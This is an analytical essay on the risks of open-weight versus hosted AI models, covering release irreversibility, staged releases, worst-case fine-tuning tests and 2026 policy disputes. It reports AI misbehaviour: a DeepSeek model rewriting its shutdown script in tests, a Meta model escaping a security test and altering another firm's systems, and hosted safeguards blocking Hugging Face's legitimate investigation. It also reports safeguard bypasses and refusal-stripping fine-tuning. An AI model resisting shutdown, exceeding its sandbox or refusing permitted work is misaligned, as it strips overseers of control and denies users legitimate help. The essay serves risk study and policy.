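Most people use AI through a hosted model, which runs on its developer's servers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. Zhang (2026) writes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the developer of a hosted model can update the filters that block dangerous requests, cut off a user, watch for misuse or shut the model down. A developer can do none of this to copies of an open-weight model that other people run. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests before publishing it, but other people can remove the refusals with further training.

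*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, but went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. If the same fault had turned up in gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have removed the old one from anyone's computer. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading the model more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

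A developer that regrets publishing a model still has some options. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* points out that ending downloads slows the spread, and that a safer replacement can make the harmful version obsolete sooner. Attackers have the least reason to switch, though, because they may want the fault that the replacement fixes.

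Suppose a fault lets people do 1 unit of harm a month, and the developer discovers it after three months. If the model is hosted, the developer can withdraw it, and the total harm is 3 units. If the weights are public and attackers use them for three years, the total is 36 units. If ending downloads after three months halves the misuse from then on, the total is 3 + 33/2 = 19.5 units. The fault is equally severe in all three cases, and the totals differ only because of how much the developer can do after discovering it.

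### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, released the hosted model Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It gave a few trusted partners a version with fewer safeguards, Claude Mythos 5, for defending computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 to cut off both models to all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

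The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that weaker models could do the same. It still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. The government lifted the order on June 30, and customers regained access the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) counts 18 days between the suspension and the lifting of the order.

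Most of the public account of the bypass comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing it down, so it is hard to judge whether the order was justified. But as the threshold formula for courts implies, officials could defend acting on limited evidence because they could reverse the order. Anthropic objected that one narrow bypass should not be enough to recall a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. This is a fair objection about severity, because even a short interruption adds up to a large loss when it affects that many people.

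If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on June 9, the order would have come three days too late. Even suspending the hosted model could not take back what users had learned from it in those three days. Anthropic also tested weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, which belongs to a family of open-weight models made by the Chinese company Moonshot. If Anthropic is right about what Kimi can do, attackers could get most of what the order denied them from a model that nobody can recall.

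Customers also become dependent on whoever can withdraw a model. A business that had built its product on Fable 5 lost the model overnight, which could not have happened if it had been running downloaded weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with hosted models, but their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. For users like these, it is an advantage that nobody else can withdraw an open-weight model or change its safeguards.

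### Accounts banned over biological research

A developer that hosts a model can also act against one user without affecting the others. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, five case studies involved researchers who used Claude for advanced biology that might also help someone develop a weapon. Anthropic banned their accounts and strengthened its safeguards. In Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, the company calls the researchers "working scientists" and says it does not claim they meant any harm.

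A ban is suitable when the evidence is this uncertain because Anthropic can restore a scientist's account if it misjudged them, whereas it cannot take back answers the scientists already have.

CBS News notes that Anthropic could discover these cases partly because Claude runs on a system it oversees. If the scientists had used an open-weight model on their own computers, Anthropic would have had nothing to examine. In the earlier formula for expected loss, publishing a model's weights therefore reduces both *d*, the chance of discovery, and *r*, the share that a remedy restores.

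But *d* is well below 1 for hosted models too. Anthropic describes criminals who stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Monitoring also reduces users' privacy somewhat. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, and it admits that this has hurt its relations with customers.

### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model continued whatever text a user gave it, fluently enough that the company worried about fake news, impersonation and automated spam. OpenAI at first published only the smallest of four versions, followed by a larger one in May, a third in August, and the full model, which had about 1.5 billion weights, in November.

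Between steps, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from each version and how much human help they needed. It also looked for misuse and estimated how soon someone else would publish a similar model. Meanwhile, it gave private access to the larger versions to some outside researchers, who studied whether readers believed the text, whether extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, and whether software could detect the model's output.

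By November, the researchers had found that readers rated the full model's text as only slightly more credible than the third version's, and that extremists could adapt the model for propaganda. OpenAI had built software that recognized most of the model's output, but the company did not think it was accurate enough to use alone. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it published the full model.

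Some AI researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get publicity. Others complained that academics could not check the company's claims or study the model's faults without the weights. In August, two computer scientists from Brown University published a replica of the full model and said others could do the same on a modest budget.

### Whether the steps could have changed the decision

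As with gene drives, releasing a model in stages helps only if a result from one stage could stop the next. The credibility study could have produced such a result, because OpenAI would have had a good reason to hold back the full model if readers had found it far more convincing than the third version. But the researchers had private access, so they could have done most of this work even if OpenAI hadn't published any of the smaller versions.

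The public releases were supposed to reveal misuse, and they were much less informative. OpenAI could not see what people did with their copies, so it had to look for signs in places such as online forums. Suppose it thought there was a 30% chance that people were seriously misusing a version, and that it had a chance *v* of seeing evidence if they were. After finding no evidence, it should have lowered its estimate to

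0.3(1 − *v*)/(1 − 0.3*v*)

If *v* is 20%, the estimate falls only from 30% to about 26%. If *v* is 80%, it falls to about 8%. A report of "no evidence of misuse" would therefore be much stronger evidence if it came from a company that could watch how people used its model.

This is a reason to begin by hosting the model. Casper and colleagues describe staged deployment as giving people partial access before a full open release, so that the developer can look for unexpected uses and change its plans. GPT-2's first three steps were irrevocable, although each released only a weaker version of the model. A developer that hosts the model first can end that stage at any time and learns more from it. It may still learn little about the most dangerous users, since someone planning an attack can wait for the weights.

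Releasing GPT-2 in stages limited the damage an early mistake could do, because the smallest version could not grow into the largest, whereas a small gene-drive release can spread widely. The nine months between the first and last releases also gave researchers time to work on detecting text the model generated.

The replica made OpenAI's last decision less important, because by November people could already download a similar model even if OpenAI refused to publish its own. As with the unilateralist's curse, the most willing publisher had decided for everyone, and a company cannot stage a release that someone else makes. GPT-2 was probably too weak for the decision to matter much either way, since much more capable models are now in everyday use.

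### Training gpt-oss toward misuse

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company needed time for more safety tests because released weights cannot be pulled back. OpenAI published the two models on August 5, along with a study of how dangerous the larger one could become.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers had been testing the wrong version of their models. Earlier reports on open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, measured how often the published model refused unsafe requests, but a determined attacker would first alter the model by training it further (fine-tuning).

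The researchers, who all worked at OpenAI, therefore acted as the attacker. They trained the larger model to stop refusing requests, then tried to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They did not publish the altered versions or the details of how they made them.

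They compared the results with OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Their reference point was o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below that threshold. They also compared the results with open-weight models that people could already download, to estimate the release's marginal risk, which is the risk it would add beyond what people could do without it.

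| Tests of the altered gpt-oss | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology, run by OpenAI | About level on one test and lower on the others | Generally the strongest, often by a small margin |
| Biology, run with the nonprofit SecureBio | About level on average | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
| Hacking | No better on any test | Not tested |

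The altered model still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Without hints, both it and o3 failed every task in simulated computer networks. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available to the public, but would not significantly advance them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and found that the altered versions did not reach High.

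Two of the open-weight models in the comparison, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, came out while OpenAI was still testing. SecureBio had compared gpt-oss only with DeepSeek R1 and had generally found gpt-oss stronger. After adding the newer models, OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was no longer much of an advance. The time spent testing therefore also made publication easier to justify, because other developers had meanwhile published comparable weights.

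### The outside review

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review the study's methods. It showed them an early draft and held a one-hour question session. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent. For example, it added a test of whether the model could find mistakes in laboratory procedures that were not available online.

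The review covered less than those figures suggest. METR (2025) explains that recommendations were in scope only if OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days. Nobody asked METR whether OpenAI should publish the weights. Under a nondisclosure agreement, METR needed OpenAI's approval for its account of the review. At OpenAI's request, it removed one reference to an earlier draft, though it says its conclusions did not change.

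A 14-day limit would be easier to defend for a hosted model, because the developer could finish the slower checks after launch and respond to what it found. With published weights, a two-month check has to be finished before release to have the same effect. As with the dam, whether the check is worth the delay depends on how likely its result is to change the decision. METR's narrow scope ruled out such checks before anyone had asked how likely that was.

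METR also asked for clear criteria for deciding when a model has reached High capability. OpenAI replied that it used a holistic process. It later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or explain how it chose them. OpenAI may have fixed its thresholds in advance, as the National Academies recommend for gene drives, but outsiders cannot check whether it did.

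### Why the worst case matters for published weights

With a hosted model, the developer chooses which version people use and can replace it. Once the weights are public, an attacker can use the most dangerous version that anyone knows how to make. Let *M*ₜ be all the changes that people know how to make to a model by time *t*, and let *C*(*m*) be how capable the model is after change *m*. The worst case at time *t* is then

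max *C*(*m*), over all *m* in *M*ₜ

People rarely forget a useful technique, so *M*ₜ keeps growing and the worst case can rise but not fall. Tests of the version a developer publishes give only one value of *C*. Wallace and colleagues tried to estimate the maximum, so their test is much better suited to an irreversible act. They were also right to run it before release, because the years between a death sentence and an execution leave time to find mistakes, while the publication of weights is irreversible at once.

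However, the researchers could only use techniques that existed in 2025. A model that is just below a threshold at release may cross it later as techniques improve. Suppose the threshold is 100, the worst-case test gives 90, and later techniques add 15. The developer of a hosted model could launch it at 90, then add safeguards or withdraw it if better techniques appeared. The developer of an open-weight model could not recall the weights, so the model would need to score below 85 at release. Both models have the same score and could do the same harm, so the larger margin is needed only because the release is irrevocable.

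The test may also have fallen short of what was possible in 2025. Wallace and colleagues say that they had limited training material and used fairly simple supporting software. Most of their tests used harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones, and covered only two fields. METR adds that the study did not consider attackers who benefit from someone else's larger investment. For instance, a biology company might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research, then publish the result.

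A bad result would have been a strong reason not to publish, but a good one is weaker evidence of safety. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in 2026 that current tests can show an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Anthropic had the same problem that year with Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model. It could not confidently rule out that the model might help some state weapons programs, but it could at least keep watching how people used the model after release.

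The worst case may matter less as a model ages, because attackers will have little use for gpt-oss if they can download something better, and defenders will improve as well. This is probably the best reason to think that its release will prove harmless. But it depends on other developers continuing to publish stronger models, which would bring its own dangers. If governments stopped them, gpt-oss would remain available, along with every technique for making it more dangerous. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could gradually reach High capability even if each one added little.

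### Worst-case testing since gpt-oss

The UK AI Security Institute calls worst-case testing with hostile fine-tuning a crucial step before any open-weight release, but Casper and colleagues list tampering tests among the field's unsolved problems. Developers also lack a common way to describe the attacker they are testing against. Zhang found in June 2026 that they routinely leave their assumptions about the attacker unstated or inconsistent. One developer's "worst case" may therefore be a lone amateur, while another's is a team with a million dollars to spend on computing. Zhang proposes that developers specify the attacker's skill, knowledge, organization, infrastructure, money and time before testing begins.

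Outsiders can run their own tests once the weights are public, but by then the developer can do much less with the results. In 2026 the security company Mindgard bypassed the safeguards of Kimi 2.6, another of Moonshot's open-weight models, and obtained dangerous information from it. CBS News reports that Mindgard told Moonshot and had not heard back.

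## Rules at Z.ai and DeepSeek for publishing weights

OpenAI designed its worst-case tests for a single release. In 2026, two Chinese developers known for open-weight models set out more general rules. Z.ai helped write a framework for deciding when to publish weights, and DeepSeek announced its own policy. Both the framework and the policy set stricter conditions for publishing a model's weights than for hosting it.

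This comparison holds severity fixed, because the model and the worst thing anyone could do with it are the same whether or not the developer publishes the weights. But once the weights are published, the developer can't take the model back, and it can no longer see or filter what people do with it. A stricter rule for published weights might be a response to either change.

### Why Z.ai's framework sets a lower threshold

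Staff of Z.ai and of Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote the framework together. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open-weight releases "one-directional", because a company can publish a closed model later but nobody can close a published one. They conclude that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted model, for three reasons:

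- No single company controls how people use the model, so the same capability is more likely to lead to misuse that nobody stops.
- One release reaches every kind of user at once, from people who copy tricks they find online to teams with a developer's resources. A skilled team can also strip out the safeguards and republish the model for everyone else.
- A developer can judge a hosted model with its filters and monitoring in place. For published weights, it has to consider the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of them by fine-tuning.

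All three reasons concern control, and they would apply in the first week after a release. Even if a developer could make its weights stop working everywhere on a chosen date, attackers could run the model without filters until then, so the threshold should still be lower than for a hosted model. Permanence is a further reason, which is easy to miss because it nearly always accompanies the loss of control.

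An example with invented numbers can separate them. Suppose a model does 1 unit of harm a month with its developer's filters and 4 units a month without them. The developer takes 3 months to realize the model is too dangerous, and people would otherwise go on using it for 36 months.

| | Total harm if the developer can withdraw the model | Total harm if nobody can |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With filters and monitoring | 3 | 36 |
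| Without them | 12 | 144 |

A hosted model is at the top left and published weights are at the bottom right, where the harm is 48 times as great. Losing control accounts for a factor of 4 and permanence for a factor of 12. The other two cases are rare. One would be a hosted model whose developer had promised never to withdraw it, and the other would be weights with a remote off switch. Tse and colleagues mention encryption and hardware schemes that would let a model run only with authorization, but nobody has demonstrated them on a model as large as today's best.

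An off switch would also prevent less harm than the table suggests, because a developer that can't watch its model will be slow to notice misuse. If the developer took 12 months to notice, the total would be 48 and the switch would prevent two thirds of the harm, compared with more than nine tenths at 3 months.

Tse and colleagues add a fourth factor: how well a society can withstand the harm, for instance through better computer security or checks on orders for synthetic DNA. They say the same model can be above or below the threshold depending on how resilient the receiving society is at the time of release. This approach suits a hosted service, which a company can offer in one country and withhold in another. But published weights reach every country and stay there, so developers also need to consider the least prepared countries and how defenses will change in the years after release.

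### Three zones and the release of GLM-5.3

The framework has three zones. If a model's risk is broadly acceptable even after other people have removed its safeguards, the model is in the green zone and its developer can publish the weights in full. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with extra measures, so the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages. In the red zone, the developer should suspend the release until it has evaluated the model again.

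Hosting and publishing differ most in the yellow zone. In an earlier, more general framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the main measures for yellow-zone models are identity checks on users, filters on inputs and outputs, and oversight of where customers use the model. None of these works once the weights are public. Tse and colleagues therefore suggest alternatives such as giving access to vetted researchers, or hosting the model while the developer decides whether to publish the weights, which keeps both options open.

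Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, it cited dual-use risks and first had vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then widened access, including through its API, which lets other programs use the hosted model. It published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations.

This sequence was better than OpenAI's for GPT-2 because Z.ai could apparently have ended every step except the last. But Tse and colleagues, three of whom work for Z.ai, do not say what result would have stopped the final step. If no result would have stopped it, the earlier steps did not test whether Z.ai should publish.

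According to the framework, a developer that later decides a published model belongs in the red zone cannot reverse the release. Other people then have to respond. Sites that host models can stop offering it and check who downloads similar ones. Researchers can look for modified versions, sometimes using watermarks in the weights, and companies can warn one another about attacks. These measures are fairly weak, because attackers can defeat watermarks with some effort and restrictions on the original model often don't carry over to the modified copies that people upload.

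The remaining measures do more to prevent harm than to control copies of the weights. A company that refuses to make a dangerous DNA sequence can prevent an irreversible outcome, even though the release itself can't be undone. The largest models also take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and retrain, which for now limits the danger mostly to well-resourced attackers. That protection will weaken as computing gets cheaper, while the weights remain available.

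### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of its risk policy on its website on December 3, 2026. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that the company had taken the document down by the next day, but gives no reason. Other people had already saved copies. The removal may mean little, but it shows that DeepSeek can withdraw a policy overnight even though it can't withdraw the models it publishes under that policy.

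The policy covers four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading models overall. Exame (2026) notes that a model can trail the leaders in general rankings and still be worryingly good at one dangerous task, which is a good reason to compare models area by area.

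程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, an article from the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi, gives the conditions at each level.

| Level | Capability in the area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual evaluations |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | An analysis against "red lines" for unacceptable risk; strict safeguards, preferably ones that still work after release; approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee; staged release to be considered |
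| L3 | At or above the frontier | No publication unless the red-line analysis finds a safety margin and DeepSeek documents it internally |

Approval to host a model does not include approval to publish it. For every model it plans to publish, DeepSeek also says it will run tests without the filters used in its online service. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, it can pause the release, use a different version of the model or remove dangerous capabilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

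Testing without filters addresses a developer's weak control over released weights, since DeepSeek would need the test just as much if it could recall the weights a week later. Removing the filters can change the results greatly. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in an evaluation by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% of the time with them.

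That result is also relevant to loss of control, which Tse and colleagues left out of Z.ai's framework because they saw no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse than hosting does. One test is limited evidence, but it suggests that a provider's filters can suppress this kind of behavior as well as misuse. Publication is also permanent, so the developer could not shut down every copy of a published model that began to resist its operators.

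DeepSeek considers what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the company distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to. This is sensible for a hosted model, but harmless tendencies are less reassuring once a model's weights are published, because others can train it to behave differently.

The L2 conditions that address permanence most directly are the preference for durable safeguards and the suggestion of a staged release. According to 程, DeepSeek records five things when it estimates a risk: severity, likelihood, uncertainty, what the release adds to existing risk, and what it adds together with other releases. Reversibility is not one of them. Permanence affects the decision through the choice of channel, but DeepSeek does not add it to the total as an extra harm, which fits the weaker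 claim about irreversibility.

One safeguard in DeepSeek's policy looks doubtful. The company says that its license and terms of use will cover the harms it has identified, but ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek publishes weights mainly under the MIT license, a permissive software license that does not forbid particular uses. Stricter terms might not help much. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) recounts that Meta prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but people in China allegedly used them for military purposes anyway.

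### A reference point that never falls

Irreversibility can also weaken DeepSeek's safeguards. L1 depends on the strongest open-weight model, and since nobody can recall published weights, that reference point can rise but not fall. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 70 in some area and the frontier is at 90. A new model that scores 75 is in L2 and needs a red-line analysis. Once DeepSeek publishes that model, another that scores 74 is in L1 and doesn't need the analysis. After two more releases that each raise the reference point by 5, it is at 85, and a model that scores 84 is also in L1.

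Other companies' models can also raise the reference point in DeepSeek's policy. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can publish, with little evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. If a rival published a model that had crossed a red line, DeepSeek's policy would put a slightly weaker DeepSeek model in the level with the fewest conditions.

DeepSeek could defend this by arguing that the marginal risk is small, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. But a model with a lower score may be smaller, cheaper to run or easier to retrain, so attackers may still prefer it. Small additions to risk can also accumulate, as the gpt-oss researchers warned. Tse and colleagues want developers to review the cumulative effect from time to time, and DeepSeek says it will record that effect.

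The upper reference point also moves. If other companies' best models improve from 90 to 100, a model that scores 92 drops from L3 to L2 even though it is just as dangerous as before. The red-line analysis is meant to prevent this error, because it measures risk against a fixed limit rather than against competitors. Requiring at least a short version of it at L1 would be safer.

### The safety margin at L3

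By default, DeepSeek does not publish the weights of a model at or above the frontier. The company must find a margin of safety before publishing them. Hosting the same model does not require this margin.

As with gpt-oss, the margin has to cover both errors in today's test and techniques that people develop later. Let *e* be the possible error in the test, *g* the yearly gain from better techniques, and *T* the number of years before the developer can correct a mistake. The margin should then be at least

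*e* + *gT*

If *e* is 5 points and *g* is 5 points a year, a developer that reviews its hosted model every three months needs a margin of about 6 points. If it publishes the weights and people use them for three years, it needs a margin of 20 points. Weak control can also make *e* larger, since attackers who hold the weights can try more methods than the developer did. But the difference between 6 and 20 comes entirely from *T*, so this kind of margin accounts for irreversibility separately from weak control. DeepSeek's margin will do so only if the company allows for techniques that don't exist yet.

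程 lists how to quantify the margin as one of the policy's open problems. The red lines come from the earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news report, DeepSeek says these lines rest mainly on expert judgment and an emerging international discussion. That may be the best basis available, but it means that both ends of the margin are set by judgment.

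The policy requires DeepSeek to document the margin only internally. An ethics committee has to approve publication. It has at least seven members from the company's management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts if it thinks they are needed. Some members therefore work for the teams that want to release the model, and no outsider has to agree.

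DeepSeek promises to publish a document with each model that summarizes the evaluations, including any by outsiders, and gives the reasons for the release. This may give other researchers enough information to challenge a decision, but only after the weights are out. DeepSeek could arrange an outside check before release. 程 reports that DeepSeek had already commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate one of its models independently. Concordia AI also helped write the red lines, so a second evaluator would be useful.

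Publishing safety test results would be a change for the industry. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies and found published safety tests for only 3.6% of them, or about 31, according to an October 2026 analysis cited by Actualno.

### The European code and *Beyond the Binary*

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. It treats being hard to reverse as one of the characteristics that contribute to a systemic risk, which is roughly a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Tse and colleagues apply a similar criterion to the release of weights rather than to the risk.

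Regulators need to consider both whether the harm can be reversed and whether the release can be, because one may be reversible when the other is not. A terrorist might use a hosted model to help start a pandemic, which would be irreversible even if the developer banned him the same day. Published weights might let people produce convincing spam, which nobody could stop at the source but which email companies could learn to block. If regulators looked only at the harm, they would treat the hosted model as the greater concern and might miss the developer's inability to correct mistakes with the published one. If they looked only at the release, they would demand the same care for a spam generator as for a model that could help make weapons.

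The Code covers both open-weight and hosted models. According to Özcan and colleagues, it encourages developers to put safeguards in place before release, document the model clearly and tell users about the risks, because misuse is hard to monitor once weights are public. These steps mainly compensate for the developer's loss of control, though the permanence of release is a reason to finish them beforehand.

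*Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, goes further and proposes that developers publish a model only when there is credible evidence that they can manage its risks. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models have "no undo button". Most models could remain open. For those above a safety threshold but useful to science, developers could offer downloads to vetted researchers, as some medical databases do. They could also provide sandboxes, where researchers use a model without getting its weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these tiers.

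A developer that checks researchers' credentials before letting them download a model has more control over who gets it, but can't recall the copies. If 200 researchers hold copies and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking theirs, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. After a leak, the model is effectively public. If researchers use the model in a sandbox instead, the developer keeps the weights and can end anyone's access at any time. Developers should therefore prefer sandboxes even to a carefully chosen list of downloaders if permanence is their main worry.

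Some research needs the weights themselves, such as studies of how a model works internally. A sandbox that let researchers inspect and alter the weights on the developer's machines might meet much of that need, but someone would have to pay for and maintain it.

### Filtering the training data

Developers usually train a language model on an enormous amount of text, then train it further to refuse dangerous requests. The second step changes how the model responds but leaves much of what it knows in place. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful examples can undo the refusal training, and that an attacker can get the model to write those examples. Methods that try to remove knowledge after training have often only hidden it. Researchers have defeated some of the best of these methods by fine-tuning a model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

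Before training begins, the developer filters out documents on subjects such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous, so the model never learns from them. An attacker then has to find the missing material and teach it to the model, which is much harder than removing its refusals. In the studies that Tse and colleagues cite, models trained on filtered data resisted hostile fine-tuning far better than models that developers tried to make safe after training, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

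A safeguard's durability matters more when the model's release is permanent. If attackers need two months to strip out a safeguard, and people use the model for 36 months, the safeguard protects the public for about 6% of that time. The developer of a hosted model could repair the same safeguard after each attack. With published weights, a safeguard that is moderately effective for years may be better than one that works almost perfectly at launch but fails within weeks.

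Filtering doesn't stop an attacker from giving the model dangerous documents along with a question, or connecting it to a tool that searches for them, and the filtered model may be able to use what it reads. Researchers also don't yet know which texts give a model which abilities, or how to identify those texts reliably in a collection that large. This is probably a bigger problem for hacking than for biology, because much of what a hacker needs is ordinary programming. Actualno reports that the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent have released models with reduced hacking abilities. How well those reductions survive fine-tuning will matter more than how the models behave as published.

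A developer that removes too much can make its model less useful to legitimate biologists. Some researchers are trying to avoid this by training certain abilities into separate parts of a model, so that the developer can leave those parts out when it publishes the rest. It could then keep the complete model on its own servers for approved users. Tse and colleagues say this has so far worked only in small models.

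## The 2026 dispute over restricting open-weight models

Z.ai and DeepSeek can drop their own conditions for publishing weights, but in the summer of 2026 governments began to consider binding ones. Moonshot had just announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration weighed sanctions on Chinese companies it accused of stealing American research through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that Beijing was apparently considering its own export restrictions.

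### The letter and Amodei's reply

On July 24, a group of technology companies published an open letter against restricting open weights. The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* puts the initial number of signatories at 25 firms. Three days later there were 77 signatories, according to PPC Land (2026), and Microsoft eventually closed the list at more than 270. OpenAI was not among the first to sign but joined within days, while Anthropic never signed.

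Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) accepts that released weights are permanently beyond the developer's control and that modified versions "are difficult to trace or reverse", but its signatories deny that this justifies a prohibition. They argue that open weights let small organizations build on advanced models cheaply, give defenders tools as good as the attackers', and allow outsiders to find and fix faults. They also warn that relying on a few closed models leaves critical technology "in the hands of a few providers".

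Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered in a company post on July 27. He wrote that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He thought stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the terrorists or criminals misusing them. Instead, he wanted tighter controls on selling chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

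He did say that open weights may carry a higher risk, since their developers can hardly monitor them and can never withdraw them. He was also not convinced by the letter's claims that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers.

Both sides had money at stake. Many of the signatories sell the chips and cloud computing that open models run on, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among the critics who saw a danger of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors.

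### Proposals for review and export controls

The United States already had a voluntary review program. An executive order of June 2 told agencies to set up a framework under which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful new model before sharing it with other partners. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, Mark MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, complained in August that the program apparently left out open-weight models. He pointed out that Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. An earlier, closed version had escaped from a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. He argued that publishing the weights was no reason for Meta to test the new version less rigorously.

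Lawmakers then proposed compulsory reviews. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that in September, Senate negotiators wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models. On November 10, two House members introduced the American AI Security Act, which would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to certain models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that the agency would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations, but could go ahead with the release if the government missed its deadline.

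That last provision, like the 14-day limit on METR's review of gpt-oss, makes more sense for a hosted model, which the company could still restrict if the NSA found a danger in the third month. Congress could let hosted models launch when the deadline passes but require a finished review before anyone publishes weights. It would then need another way to stop the agency from delaying forever.

By December 4 there were three broader bills. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest by requiring approval before any release. None of the bills was law yet. Democrats had won both houses of Congress in November, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s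 worst harms* (2026) notes that President Trump has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry.

Other proposals address the use of Chinese models. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced in October, would keep Chinese open-weight models off American government devices. Officials also discussed making companies disclose their use of such models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. These measures might reduce American dependence on China, but they would not take the weights away from an attacker.

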